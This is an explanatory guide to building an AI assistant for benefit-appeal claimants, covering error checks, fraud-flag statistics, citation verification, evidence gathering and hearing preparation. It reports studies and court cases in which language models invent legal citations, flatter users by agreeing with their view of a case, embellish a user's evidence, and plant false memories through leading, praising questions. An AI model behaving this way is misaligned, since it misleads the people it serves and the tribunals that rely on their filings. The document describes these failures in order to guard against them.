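2. Wrong data. Compare each important entry with a document from the time, such as a payslip, tenancy agreement or cancelled ticket. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a family who booked a trip to Portugal in 2023 but couldn't go because of a serious illness. HMRC wrote to them two years later as if they had gone.
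3. Wrong inference from data. Assume that every record is accurate, then look for an innocent explanation that would produce the same records. Maria did fly out of Belfast, and there really was no record of a return flight, but she had come home by road. Income averaging in Robodebt failed the same test.
4. Wrong rule. Find the rule that applied on the date of the decision and go through its conditions and exceptions one at a time. Some parents can receive Child Benefit while they live abroad, including crown servants posted overseas and some people covered by the Brexit withdrawal agreement. For them, HMRC could be right about the move and wrong to stop the money.
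5. Wrong arithmetic. Recalculate the result from the agency's own figures, then again from the corrected ones.
6. Ignored discretion. Check whether the agency had to take the step or only had the power to. If it had a choice, look in the file for any sign that it considered this claimant's circumstances. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had discretion over how to act when somebody's eligibility was in doubt, so it could have asked questions first and kept paying.
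7. Unfair procedure. Establish whether the agency told her what it suspected, showed her the evidence, and gave her a realistic chance to reply before it acted. Law Centre NI, a legal advice charity, told The Detail that suspending Child Benefit without adequate evidence was "arguably unlawful".

Unfair procedure comes last because it seldom wins an ordinary benefit appeal by itself. A tribunal that decides the case afresh can usually make up for an unfair process by hearing the claimant properly. The complaint may be much stronger in judicial review, where the court considers only whether the decision was lawful.

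The assistant should finish the list even after it finds an error, because a decision can be wrong in several ways and the agency may dispute the first error. It should also record which document proves each error, so that it can write each one up as a ground of appeal.

### Running the calculation in code

Ordinary code should do the sums, as it does for deadlines, and it should print every step with the figure used, the document that figure came from and the rule applied. The claimant can then recognise her own wages or spot a payment she never received, and a tribunal can redo the sum by hand.

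A printed calculation can reveal how an agency arrived at its figures. In one real case, San Diego County stopped a single person's benefits from CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, because her monthly income was over the $2,082 limit. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) lists that income as $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41. Someone paid weekly wouldn't recognise either figure. But $728.11 is $168 × 4.334 and $1,950.30 is $450 × 4.334, so the county had apparently converted weekly payments into monthly ones using the average number of weeks in a month.

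| Step | County's figures | If unemployment benefit lasted two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $168 × 4.334 = $728.11 | $168 × 4.334 = $728.11 |
| Unemployment benefit | $450 × 4.334 = $1,950.30 | $450 × 2 = $900.00 |
| Total monthly income | $2,678.41 | $1,628.11 |
| Limit for one person | $2,082.00 | $2,082.00 |
| Result | Over by $596.41 | Under by $453.89 |

The right-hand column is hypothetical, and nothing suggests that this county was wrong. But federal rules provide for the conversion when someone expects a full month's income, so a claimant whose unemployment benefit was about to end would have a good argument. She probably wouldn't find that argument if the assistant told her only that $2,678.41 is more than $2,082.

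Code can contain errors too, as Robodebt did. A specialist should check the code against the regulations, test it on cases with known answers, and update it when the rules or rates change. If the assistant's result differs from the agency's, the assistant should show the first line where the two calculations differ, because either could be wrong.

### Checking a notice against California's rules

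The CalFresh case is one of those Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used to test a system that checks the agency's stated reason. OpenAI's o1 language model translated California's eligibility regulations into logical statements. For example, if a household's gross income is above the limit for its size, the household is not eligible. Each statement keeps a reference to the regulation it came from. The model then translated the explanation in the agency's notice into the same form, and the system added the facts of the case.

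A program called a solver does the checking by working out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If they can't, it identifies a small group of conflicting statements and the regulations behind them. In the San Diego case, the solver found that excess income was a valid reason for stopping the benefits. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the same reason, it reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

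The test used 50 cases from California's public register of hearing decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Each case appeared once with its real outcome and once with the outcome reversed. The system classified about 98% correctly. It was less reliable at identifying the regulation involved, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a scale of 0 to 1. The score falls when the system misses the right regulation or adds irrelevant ones.

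The 98% is weak evidence of how well the system would find faults in real notices. A notice that grants benefits because somebody earns too much is an obvious contradiction, and few agencies would send one. Real notices are more likely to give a valid reason with a wrong figure, or to leave out an exception. The researchers also state that the system tests the explanation and not the decision. If the county had recorded the wrong unemployment benefit, its notice could still have passed.

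An appeals assistant could use a checker like this to find the governing regulation and catch notices whose reasons don't support the result. It would help mainly with wrong rules, and the claimant would still have to check the records herself.

### What a fraud flag proves

When an agency has used a fraud model, the file may contain a flag or a high risk score. Even a fairly good model produces mostly false alarms when fraud is rare, though a flag looks to a claimant like an accusation backed by science. Suppose an agency runs a model on 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. If the model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest claims, it flags 160 fraudulent claims and 980 honest ones.

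| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flags (14%) are right. Yet the model classifies 8,980 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so the agency could truthfully call it 90% accurate. In general, the share of flags that are right is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *s* is the share of fraud the model catches and *f* is the share of honest claims it wrongly flags. If the model wrongly flagged only 1% of honest claims, there would be 98 false alarms and 62% of flags would be right.

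A flagged claim in this example is still seven times as likely to be fraudulent as the average claim, so the agency has reason to look at it, but not to stop the money or demand repayment, since six out of seven flagged people are honest. The claimant should ask what share of past flags proved correct, and whether the share was lower for people in her position. In the child benefit scheme, about 39% of flags proved correct overall, but only 10% did in Northern Ireland.

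France's family benefits agency, CAF, uses a model to score claimants and choose whom to investigate, and the Danish and Swedish benefit agencies have used similar models. Claimants often can't appeal against being selected, because an appeal usually requires a decision about entitlement, and opening an investigation doesn't change what the agency pays. In the UK, claimants generally can't appeal to the tribunal even when the agency suspends their payments, although they can if it then ends their award.

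In *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), 14 experts in AI regulation and design considered the French system from the point of view of an imaginary claimant it had flagged. The study distinguishes between challenges in and out of court, and between individual and collective ones. Collective challenges are better suited to contesting how the model selects people, because a single claimant can rarely see whether it picks out people like her too often. In October 2024, a group of French organisations asked the country's highest administrative court to stop CAF's scoring.

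A claimant can complain to the agency or the data protection regulator about how the agency selected her for investigation. She should also respond to the investigation, because she may lose her benefit if she doesn't. If the case reaches an appeal, the assistant should argue that the flag was a reason to ask questions and that the agency now needs evidence about her particular claim.

### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

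A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result, for example "had your income been lower, you would have qualified". It is easy to produce and understand, and it doesn't require the agency to reveal its model. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment suggests that an organisation might meet its duty to explain by describing how different data would have changed the outcome. Researchers disagree about whether these explanations help people overturn decisions.

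Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that explanations mostly don't help people show that a decision was wrong. Counterfactuals are designed to help someone get a different result next time, so they assume the decision was correct, which is what a person contesting it disputes. An explanation can occasionally expose an absurdity, such as a model that would have approved a loan if the applicant had asked for more money. But this proves only that the model is wrong about some case close to the applicant's. Most models make some mistakes, and this one may still be right about the applicant. The paper proves similar limits for two other popular methods, LIME, which estimates how much each fact pushed the result up or down, and Anchors, which finds a set of facts that was enough to produce the result.

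Freiesleben and colleagues identify stronger evidence. They argue that a decision should change if the agency had wrong information about the person and the correct information gives a different result. It should also change if relevant evidence that the model never considered would reverse the outcome, as Maria's journey home through Dublin did. More unusually, they would let people rely on disagreement between models that are equally accurate overall. Such models can disagree about individuals because developers make many arbitrary choices when training them.

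Suppose an agency trains 100 such models, and 70 flag a claimant while 30 don't. If the agency has no good reason to prefer the model it used, the chance that the model misclassified her data is at least 30%, according to the paper's proof. This minimum is the smaller of the two shares, so it can't exceed 50%, and disagreement alone can't show that a decision is probably wrong. Disagreement is more useful against an agency that has the burden of proof and little evidence besides the model. But the claimant can't run the test herself, and few agencies will train 100 models voluntarily.

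Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are somewhat more hopeful, partly because they ask only whether an explanation gives someone enough to demand a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it justifies reversing the decision. By this lower standard, counterfactuals can be powerful evidence of discrimination. If a parent in the Netherlands had learned that officials would not have examined her application had she been a Dutch citizen, she would have had strong grounds for complaint.

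But she would have needed to receive that particular explanation. Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and an agency that wants to avoid a challenge can choose one that reveals no grounds for it. A model might also treat somebody worse only because of a combination of characteristics, such as sex and nationality. With five characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check.

Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong data. In their example, a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because its record of her debts is out of date. She would discover this only if the explanation happened to mention a debt level that she knew she was already below. It would be much simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it was correct. For other errors, they propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with a caseworker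 to help choose them. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test different inputs. Neither group tested its proposals with claimants, so it is unclear how well claimants could use them.

Both papers support an appeals assistant getting the records first and using counterfactuals to decide what to check. When the benefit rules are public, the assistant can change one figure at a time in its own calculation and see which changes alter the result. In the CalFresh case, halving the wages would still leave the claimant over the limit, but counting only two weeks of unemployment benefit would bring her under it, so the assistant should ask her when the unemployment payments end before asking her to find every payslip. When the agency used a secret risk model, the assistant can't run this test and has to ask the agency which changes would have altered the result.

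## Drafting the appeal and preparing for the hearing

To win an appeal, the claimant must show the reviewer why an error changes the result. A ground of appeal states the decision she challenges, the rule that governs it, the facts, the evidence for each fact, and the result she wants. The assistant can store these as five fields and begin drafting only when all five are filled. Each error should have its own ground, so that a reviewer who rejects one can still accept another.

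In 2017 the Australian campaign group GetUp launched FraudStop, a free website that more than 8,500 people used to challenge Robodebt letters. GetUp's *Fight back against Centrelink debt claims* explains that the site turned a few details and the person's own explanation into a request for review, and also requested their Centrelink file. This took under five minutes, which helps when a deadline is close. But GetUp's *Whistleblower*, a petition based on an insider's account, alleged that staff corrected errors on appeal only if the person specifically identified them. If so, a quick letter that said only that the debt was wrong would often have failed.

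### A letter for the shop worker

The averaging software charged the invented shop worker $2,275 plus a 10% penalty. In this example, she received the notice in March 2017 and still has her bank statements, most of her payslips, and a certificate from her employer giving her last day at work. The left-hand column contains her complete request for internal review.

| The letter | Why the sentence is there |
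|---|---|
| Please review your decision of 6 March 2017 that I owe $2,502.50 for 30 December 2015 to 28 June 2016. | Identifies the decision, so nobody can treat the letter as a general complaint. |
| I dispute both the $2,275 debt and the $227.50 penalty. | Stops the reviewer from leaving the penalty in place. |
| My benefit depended on what I earned in each fortnight. | States the rule. |
| I earned $1,000 a fortnight from 1 July to 29 December 2015 and claimed no benefit then (payslips, pages 1–12). | Accounts for all the wages the employer reported. |
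| I earned nothing while I was on benefit, and I reported this correctly (employer's certificate, page 13; bank statements, pages 14–20). | Gives the decisive fact and the evidence for it. |
| You appear to have spread my $13,000 over 26 fortnights, which would reduce my benefit by $175 in each of 13 fortnights, or exactly $2,275. | Shows the reviewer where the error is. "Appear" is honest, because the notice didn't explain the calculation. |
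| An annual total doesn't show what I earned in a particular fortnight, so it doesn't prove an overpayment. | Returns the burden of proof to the agency. |
| I no longer have one payslip from September 2015, so please use your powers to get the payroll records if you need them. | Admits the gap before the agency finds it, and asks the agency to fill it. |
| Please cancel the debt and the penalty and refund anything I have paid. | States the result she wants. |
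| If you still think I owe something, please recalculate it from my actual earnings in each fortnight and send me the working. | Asks for the next best result, and for what she would need in a further appeal. |
| Please pause recovery until you have decided. | Protects her income in the meantime. |

The letter leaves out her opinion of the agency and her difficulty in paying. The difficulty in paying belongs in a separate request for smaller deductions. The letter also cites no section number or case. An internal reviewer can understand it without these citations, and the assistant should add any only after checking them. Before she sends the letter, the assistant should calculate her entitlement from the real fortnightly figures, because a review can occasionally increase a debt, as GetUp warned its users.

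### Checking the law

Language models still invent legal sources. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 legal drafting tasks. About a quarter of the earliest models' case citations were false, meaning that the case didn't exist or the reference belonged to a different one. The rate fell to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but was 6.6% with GPT-5.1. If each citation has a 6.6% chance of being false, a document with ten citations has about an even chance of containing at least one false one. Stronger models have appeared since, but the assistant should put every source through the same four checks:

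1. Retrieve the source. Download the regulation or judgment from an official or established database and keep a copy. A model's summary doesn't count.
2. Confirm that it exists. The name, reference number, court and date must all belong to the same case. If a search finds nothing, somebody should look elsewhere before calling the case fake. A free American database lacked 132 of the genuine citations in Liu and colleagues' test, and one model wrongly flagged two-thirds of those.
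3. Confirm that it is in force. Find the version of the regulation that applied on the date of the decision, and check whether a later ruling has overturned the case. Free American databases don't show whether a case is still good law, Liu and colleagues warn, so the operator may need a paid service.
4. Confirm that it supports the point. Put the exact words of the source beside the sentence in the draft and compare them.

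The last check, whether a source supports the claim it is cited for, is the hardest to automate. Suppose a draft cites the 2026 British case of the couple who missed an extra payment for carers, and claims that ignorance of the law always excuses a late request. The case is real, current and on the right subject, but the judge decided only that the regulation didn't rule out ignorance as a reason. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 versions of language models on such errors. When he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the error 93–100% of the time. When he changed only the page number in citations from court opinions, they detected it 37–61% of the time, often accepting a page because it discussed the right topic. Instructing them to check the page itself helped, but also made them reject more correct citations.

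A checker does better with one small claim at a time. *L-MARS* (2025) describes a system that splits an answer into single factual claims and compares each with its cited source alone, ignoring any other evidence for the claim. It then labels the claim supported, partly supported or unsupported. A person still has to make the final check. The Administrative Review Tribunal (2026) forbids people to rely only on an AI tool to verify that tool's own output, and warns that a tool may confirm false information when asked.

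Most benefit appeals depend on a limited set of regulations and cases, so specialists can approve a library of these in advance, with the passage that supports each point. The assistant should cite only from that library and refer anything outside it to a specialist.

### Arguing against settled case law

Some arguments fail under current case law but deserve to be kept alive, as the Dutch parents' argument about proportionality did. Placing such an argument openly after the stronger grounds is what lawyers call arguing in the alternative. A Dutch parent with €300 missing from her receipts in 2015 could have written:

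> 1. I paid my full share of the costs. The enclosed bank statement proves that I paid the missing €300.
>
> 2. If the court does not accept this, the office should reclaim €275, in proportion to the costs I have proved, not the whole €11,000.
>
> 3. I know that the Council of State's rulings are against me on point 2. I believe the law allows a proportionate award, and I ask the court to record this argument so that I can raise it on appeal.

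Admitting that earlier rulings go against her does her case little harm, because the judge probably knows them already. Leaving them out could mislead the court, and would repeat the Australian department's silence about rulings against averaging. Admitting them also makes it easy for a lower court that has to follow them to reject her argument and record it.

Recording the argument matters because higher courts are often reluctant to consider points not raised earlier. The claimant must then appeal in time or, if somebody else's test case is already under way, ask the tribunal to put her own case on hold. In Britain, people who challenge a decision only after someone else has won a test case generally get no arrears for the period before that ruling. Advisers call this the anti-test-case rule.

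### Helping with facts without supplying them

An appeals assistant may argue for the claimant, but it mustn't embellish her evidence. The Australian tribunal's direction bars people from using AI to "make up, exaggerate, change, or add to" anyone's evidence. Of these, exaggeration is the most likely to go unnoticed. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) describes how GPT-4o rewrote a tenant's note that a leak had ruined their computer. The new version called the computer essential to their personal and professional life and added that they had lost money. The researchers didn't count this as a hallucination because they allowed details that followed directly from a stated fact. But a tribunal member could question the tenant about the added details, for example by asking what work they used the computer for.

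The way a chatbot asks questions can change what people remember. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of a robbery. Some of them then answered questions from a chatbot, including five misleading ones, such as a question about the robbers' car when the robbers had come on foot. The chatbot was instructed to agree with their answers and praise them. These people afterwards gave false answers on 36% of the misleading points, compared with 11% for people who had not been questioned, and the false memories were just as common a week later.

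Careful questions can help people remember more. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, had a scripted chatbot take a short account from witnesses ten minutes after an event. A week later, those witnesses recalled 57 correct details on average, compared with 38 for people who had given no early account, without a significant increase in errors. The results may not carry over exactly to claimants, who are usually describing months of illness or work. The findings still favour asking a claimant for an account early, in neutral words, and suggesting that she keep a diary if her condition varies.

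The assistant also has to explain the legal test, because people leave out facts they don't know are relevant. Advicenow's *PIP mandatory reconsideration tool* tells claimants to choose "can't do it" if they can manage a task only badly, unsafely, slowly or occasionally. Without that instruction, many people with these difficulties would say they can cook. Explaining the test is legitimate help, but a claimant who hears it first may fit her account to it. The assistant should therefore begin by asking "What happens when you make a meal?", record the answer, then explain the test and ask how often each problem occurs.

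The same limit applies to dates and documents. The assistant can show the claimant her bank statement to help her work out when a job ended, but it can't pick a date for her. It can draft a letter asking her doctor how far she can walk, but it can't suggest the distance. If she doesn't know something, the assistant should say so in the draft.

She should approve each factual statement separately, because a single tick at the end of a four-page letter is too easy to give. For each statement, the assistant can show its source, either her own words or a particular document, and offer "true", "change this" and "not sure". She is responsible for the statements even if she has no lawyer. Cattell's *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI* reports a British tax case confirming that unrepresented people are responsible for the accuracy of both their evidence and their arguments.

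### Fixed templates and generated text

Fixed wording that a lawyer has approved is reliable until the law changes. It can also work well for claimants. Advicenow reports a doubled success rate for its form, based on a survey in which 52% of respondents got a better award, compared with 23% nationally. However, people who got a better award may have been more likely to reply. Templates help least when the claimant has to tell her story in an empty box without help.

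A language model can help with that box. Lauritsen and Westermann gave GPT-4o 15 flawed texts (five letters to a landlord, five sale contracts and five employment contracts) and had it ask for the missing information and rewrite them. All five letters and four of the sale contracts met the requirements. But only one of the employment contracts was correct. For those, the model had to fill in the blanks of a fixed text, and it often changed wording it should have left alone. GPT-4o is now an old model, but there is no reason to take that risk with any model when ordinary code can insert approved wording exactly.

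Models also seem better at writing up an argument than at finding one. *BriefMe* (2025) tested how well models help with American legal briefs. GPT-4o scored 4.3 out of 5 for completing an argument with guidance but did much worse at harder tasks, including finding relevant cases. This is a good reason to give the model a ground of appeal with all five fields filled in and ask it only to write the prose.

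Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Demand Letter AI* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its prototype interviews disabled tenants in California for 10 to 15 minutes, then uses a legal aid organisation's approved templates to draft a letter to the landlord, including only facts the tenant has given. The organisation's lawyers judged the drafts 80–90% ready to send. The tests used simulated clients, whose stories were probably tidier than real ones.

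Identical wording is harmless in the legal paragraphs, where a reviewer may even read a familiar argument faster, but it is damaging in the personal ones. If fifty people describe their pain in the same phrases, a tribunal member has good reason to wonder whose account it is. Generated text has this problem too. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), one model's consumer complaints were "rigid and mechanical", while evaluators praised the human drafts for their attention to detail. The assistant should keep the claimant's own phrases where it can, because "My hands give up by teatime" is better evidence than "I experience significant functional limitations".

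### Preparing for the hearing

The assistant can predict many of the tribunal's questions from the file. It should look for facts that no document supports, documents that contradict each other, and conditions of the rule that the appeal barely mentions. The shop worker should expect "Did you do any other work after December?" and "How did you report your income?" A PIP claimant in Britain may hear "How did you get here today?", which can sound like small talk but is also a question about her mobility. She should describe her condition as it was on the date of the decision, even if it has since changed.

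She can then practise aloud. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, built AI judges that question lawyers in the style of US Supreme Court justices. People who compared the AI's questions with real ones sometimes found the AI's more realistic. Five of the eight versions covered more than 60% of the legal issues raised in the real hearings, and the best caught most kinds of faulty reasoning.

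When a lawyer suddenly began arguing for the other side, the AI judges objected less than 10% of the time. They also struggled with misused numbers, a serious weakness for rehearsing a debt case. The results may differ for benefit hearings, which are less formal and depend more on facts. An assistant should build its practice questions from the gaps in the claimant's own file and use code for the figures.

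The assistant's feedback should be about how clearly she answered. It can usefully tell her "You didn't mention how often this happens," but "Say it happens every day" would be coaching. Given the false-memory experiment, praising her for a factual answer would also be unwise.

She should bring the decision letter, the numbered appeal papers, the originals of her main documents, and a one-page list of dates and grounds. She should send the tribunal any new evidence beforehand if possible, along with any requests for an interpreter, breaks or wheelchair access. A friend can help her find the right page.

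The assistant's work should normally end before the hearing begins. American public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) saw more use for AI in preparation than in the courtroom, where a lawyer can't stop mid-argument to verify an answer. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal prohibits recording or transmitting devices, including AI agents, at its hearings without express permission.

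### Disclosing the use of AI

Tribunals have different rules about what people must disclose about their use of AI, so the assistant needs a separate rule for each tribunal. In *Using artificial intelligence in appeals at the Social Security Tribunal*, in effect since July 2026, the Social Security Tribunal of Canada asks everyone to tell it when they have used AI. They should provide a link to each case they cite, or a copy if the case has no standard reference number. A tribunal member may question them about the cases and give less weight to material that contains AI errors.

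Under a direction from August 2026, Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal requires people to disclose AI use only in some cases, such as when a tool translated evidence or analysed information a witness relies on, or when the tribunal asks. They must always be able to explain which tool they used and how they checked its output. The state tribunal in New South Wales (NCAT) is stricter about evidence. It generally lets people organise information with AI but restricts the use of AI in witness statements, according to the Tenants' Union of NSW's *NCAT's procedural direction about Generative AI* (2026).

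In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, proposed in February 2026 that lawyers declare they hadn't used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports that after consultation the council's working group was still undecided about witness statements but saw no need for new rules on lawyers' written arguments. These proposals don't cover claimants who represent themselves. In the United States, Texas has proposed making everyone who signs a court filing vouch that its citations and quotations are genuine, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

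An assistant can prepare for all these rules by keeping a log of what it drafted, which sources it used and who checked them. Where disclosure is required or sensible, two sentences near the top of the document are enough: "I used an AI assistant to organise my account and draft this letter. I have checked the facts, and they are true to the best of my knowledge." The disclosure should say that a lawyer checked the law only if one did.

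## How an assistant can harm the person it represents

An appeals assistant can leave a claimant worse off than if she had never used it. It can weaken her case by relying on law that doesn't exist, or talk her out of an appeal she would have won. It can cause her to lose an award she already had, or lead her to write something that investigators later use against her. She will seldom notice these failures in time, so the operator has to design the assistant to prevent them.

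### Invented and outdated law

Marc Gunnarsson, a web developer, received two coronavirus support payments for self-employed people, totalling £12,918. HMRC demanded the money back because he had been working through his own company. He appealed without a lawyer, and the First-tier Tribunal let him keep the first payment, £6,890, because he had honestly believed he qualified and the early guidance didn't mention companies. HMRC then appealed. As the Upper Tribunal recounts in *The Commissioners for HMRC v Marc Gunnarsson* (2025), Gunnarsson filed his written argument the day before the hearing, and it cited three earlier decisions that supported him. HMRC searched public and internal databases and found that none of the three decisions existed. Gunnarsson removed the citations the same day and later admitted that he had used AI.

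Gunnarsson lost and had to repay both sums. The judges held that only his actual employment status mattered, not his honest belief about it, so the invented cases didn't decide the appeal. But all three supported the argument that his understanding was reasonable or his work had continued unchanged, and they may have made a hopeless argument look credible to him. A real decision from 2022 had gone against a fitness coach who also worked through his own company. If an assistant had found that case, Gunnarsson would at least have known which precedent he had to answer.

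The judges did not consider him "highly culpable", because he had no legal training and was short of time. They warned that they might treat another case more severely. The available sanctions include orders to pay costs, according to Cattell.

Lawyers also submit false citations. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), often called *Munir*, the Upper Tribunal examined false citations from two immigration practices. One adviser had cited a Court of Appeal case named Horleston, but the reference number belonged to a dispute about equal pay. He guessed that he had clicked on Google's AI Mode by accident. When the tribunal asked Google's AI about Horleston, it named the judges who had supposedly decided the case, and it named different ones when the tribunal reworded the question. Convincing details from an AI are therefore not evidence that a case is real.

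Lawyers who apply for judicial review in the Upper Tribunal must now sign a statement that every authority they cite exists, can be found at the reference given, and supports their point. Claimants who represent themselves don't have to sign, but an assistant that checks its citations properly will meet the same standard. The judges also thought that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citation through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who overlooks their own. They had human staff in mind, but a lawyer who takes responsibility for an assistant's legal content would be unwise to expect more leniency.

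Outdated or misapplied law is harder to spot, because the source is genuine. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that even when models look documents up, they cite real cases for rulings those cases don't contain and favour frequently cited cases over ones that fit the facts better. A newly changed rule has had little time to attract citations, so a model could rely on the old one. The claimant may learn of the mistake only when the agency replies with the current rule, after her deadline has passed. To reduce the risk, the operator can record when a specialist last checked each source in its approved library and block any source that is overdue for a check.

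An assistant can also cite law that is accurate but irrelevant to the appeal. Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer’s failed appeal against HMRC* mentions a father who used AI to fight a £2,500 child benefit charge. The tribunal dismissed his arguments as irrelevant.

### Agreeing with the claimant

Language models tend to agree with their users at the expense of accuracy, a fault known as sycophancy. It arises partly from training on human ratings, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. In an appeal, a sycophantic model may accept the claimant's theory of her case and use its legal knowledge to make it sound stronger than it is.

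*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 461 cases drawn from Chinese and American court records. Legal experts wrote two versions of each case, one giving what the client believed and the other what the court found. A simulated client had only the first version. The tested model could question this client for up to ten turns, then had to write a legal analysis. A panel of other models scored the analysis against the court's version.

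The best performer, GPT-5.5, scored 0.84 out of 1 for covering the facts but only 0.54 for dealing with the legal issues. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and wrote nothing that the conversation didn't support, but scored zero on the legal issues. It had accepted the client's view that the employer had underpaid wages without first establishing whether the client had any right to the bonus. The benchmark gave the models no documents or legal databases, and newer models have since appeared, so an appeals assistant might do better. If a claimant says "they told me I didn't need to report it", the assistant would still need to ask who told her, when, and whether she has a record.

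Other evidence suggests that sycophancy does less damage than feared. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which an ordinary model was measurably sycophantic, yet people who consulted it made more accurate decisions on average when there was an objectively right answer. Their choices also became more similar, although a more sycophantic version of the model weakened this effect. The researchers accept that people might respond differently on subjects closer to their identity. A claimant who feels that the agency has called her dishonest may well be harder to correct than someone doing an experimental task.

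An assistant can also discourage people from appealing by agreeing with their doubts. A tired claimant who writes "They're probably right, aren't they?" invites the model to say yes. If such replies stop 100 people from appealing, and each had a 60% chance of winning, about 60 of them lose money they were due. The assistant's success rate won't include these losses, whereas a tribunal will eventually expose a case that the assistant oversold.

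The operator can reduce both errors by having a fresh copy of the model assess the appeal, separately from the conversation with the claimant. This copy should receive the decision and the evidence but not the claimant's opinion of her chances, and it should write the agency's best case before it writes hers. The software can then repeat the assessment, telling the model that it is advising the agency. If the two assessments differ, a specialist should review the case.

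When an assistant assesses a claimant's case, it should explain its reasons. If it says only that she has a strong case, she may not realize that the rule supports her but she still needs to prove the date she moved. The assistant shouldn't suggest giving up unless it can identify the rule and the fact that defeat her appeal, and even then it should give her the deadline and a way to get a second opinion.

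### Admissions in a fraud investigation

Fraud usually depends on what somebody knew or intended, so an explanation meant to win sympathy can give an investigator the evidence they lack. Suppose a claimant didn't report a part-time job for two months, and the agency wants £600 back. She tells the assistant, "I was waiting to see whether the job would last." A drafting model would naturally include this human and believable reason, but it also suggests she knew about a change she had to report.

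The assistant can't replace her reason with "I didn't realise I had to tell you", because that would be false and could put her in worse trouble. It shouldn't ask for her explanation until it knows whether she is under suspicion. Even if the letter doesn't contain the word "fraud", the assistant should stop if she is invited to an interview, asked for a signed statement, or asked detailed questions about who lives with her.

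A person's conversation with the assistant can become evidence even if she never sends an appeal letter. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), prosecutors accused an executive of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and the judge ruled that prosecutors could read them. Few benefit cases involve an FBI search, but the judge's reasons did not depend on the size of the alleged fraud. The Washington Post found 12 legal cases in which a person's chat history was used (Bradbury, 2026, *Your AI chats could be used in court*).

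When the assistant recognises that the claimant may be under investigation, it should explain why it is stopping, take only the letter, the deadline and her contact details, and hand the case to a lawyer. If the deadline is too close to wait for the lawyer, she can meet it with a short request that doesn't describe what she knew: "I dispute this decision and the amount. Please send me the calculation and the evidence." The lawyer should then decide how she answers the agency's questions, since she could lose the benefit if she ignores them.

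### A review that lowers the award

A claimant who asks for a bigger award may put her existing one at risk. Suppose she receives £300 a month, and an experienced adviser estimates the possible results of an appeal as follows.

| Result | Chance | New monthly award | Change | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher award | 50% | £450 | +£150 | £225 |
| No change | 35% | £300 | £0 | £105 |
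| Award removed | 15% | £0 | −£300 | £0 |
| Average | | £330 | +£30 | £330 |

An assistant could harm her by recommending an appeal just because she gains £30 a month on average. She will appeal this award only once, and none of the possible results is £330. Suppose she has another £700 a month to live on and needs £950 for rent, food and heating, which leaves her £50 to spare now. If she wins, she will have £200 to spare, and if she loses the award, she will be £250 short every month. Taking that risk might be sensible if she has savings or a relative who could help, but it would be reckless for somebody close to eviction.

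The estimate is also sensitive to errors in judging the risk. If *q* is the chance of the higher award and *r* the chance of losing everything, the average change is 150*q* − 300*r*, which is zero when *r* is half of *q*. With a 50% chance of success, the appeal no longer gains money on average once the chance of losing the award reaches 25%. Nobody can reliably distinguish a 15% risk from a 25% risk by reading one file. Published overturn rates don't help much, because they leave out the people who ended up with less.

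The assistant should show her the average and the worst result together, in a form she can picture: "Of 20 people in your position, ten would get £450, seven would stay on £300, and three would lose the whole award." It can then ask how she would manage if she were one of the three. An adviser should check the estimates before she decides, and may be able to reduce the risk. A reviewer may have less reason to doubt her existing award if the new evidence supports both that award and the increase she wants.

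A win isn't always final, either. Gunnarsson had kept more than half of the disputed money until HMRC appealed. A claimant who wins shouldn't spend a large backdated payment until the agency's deadline to appeal has passed.

### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

The way people write reveals a good deal about them. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether it also changes the answers people get from language models. They used 8,011 real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people whose gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics were known. They placed each conversation before every test question, so that a model had the person's writing as context when it answered a question worded the same way for everyone.

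The test included 100 questions about legal rights and 100 about eligibility for US government benefits. The benefits questions covered 50 programmes, with one eligible and one ineligible person for each. The researchers tested Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion parameters), which could answer only yes or no.

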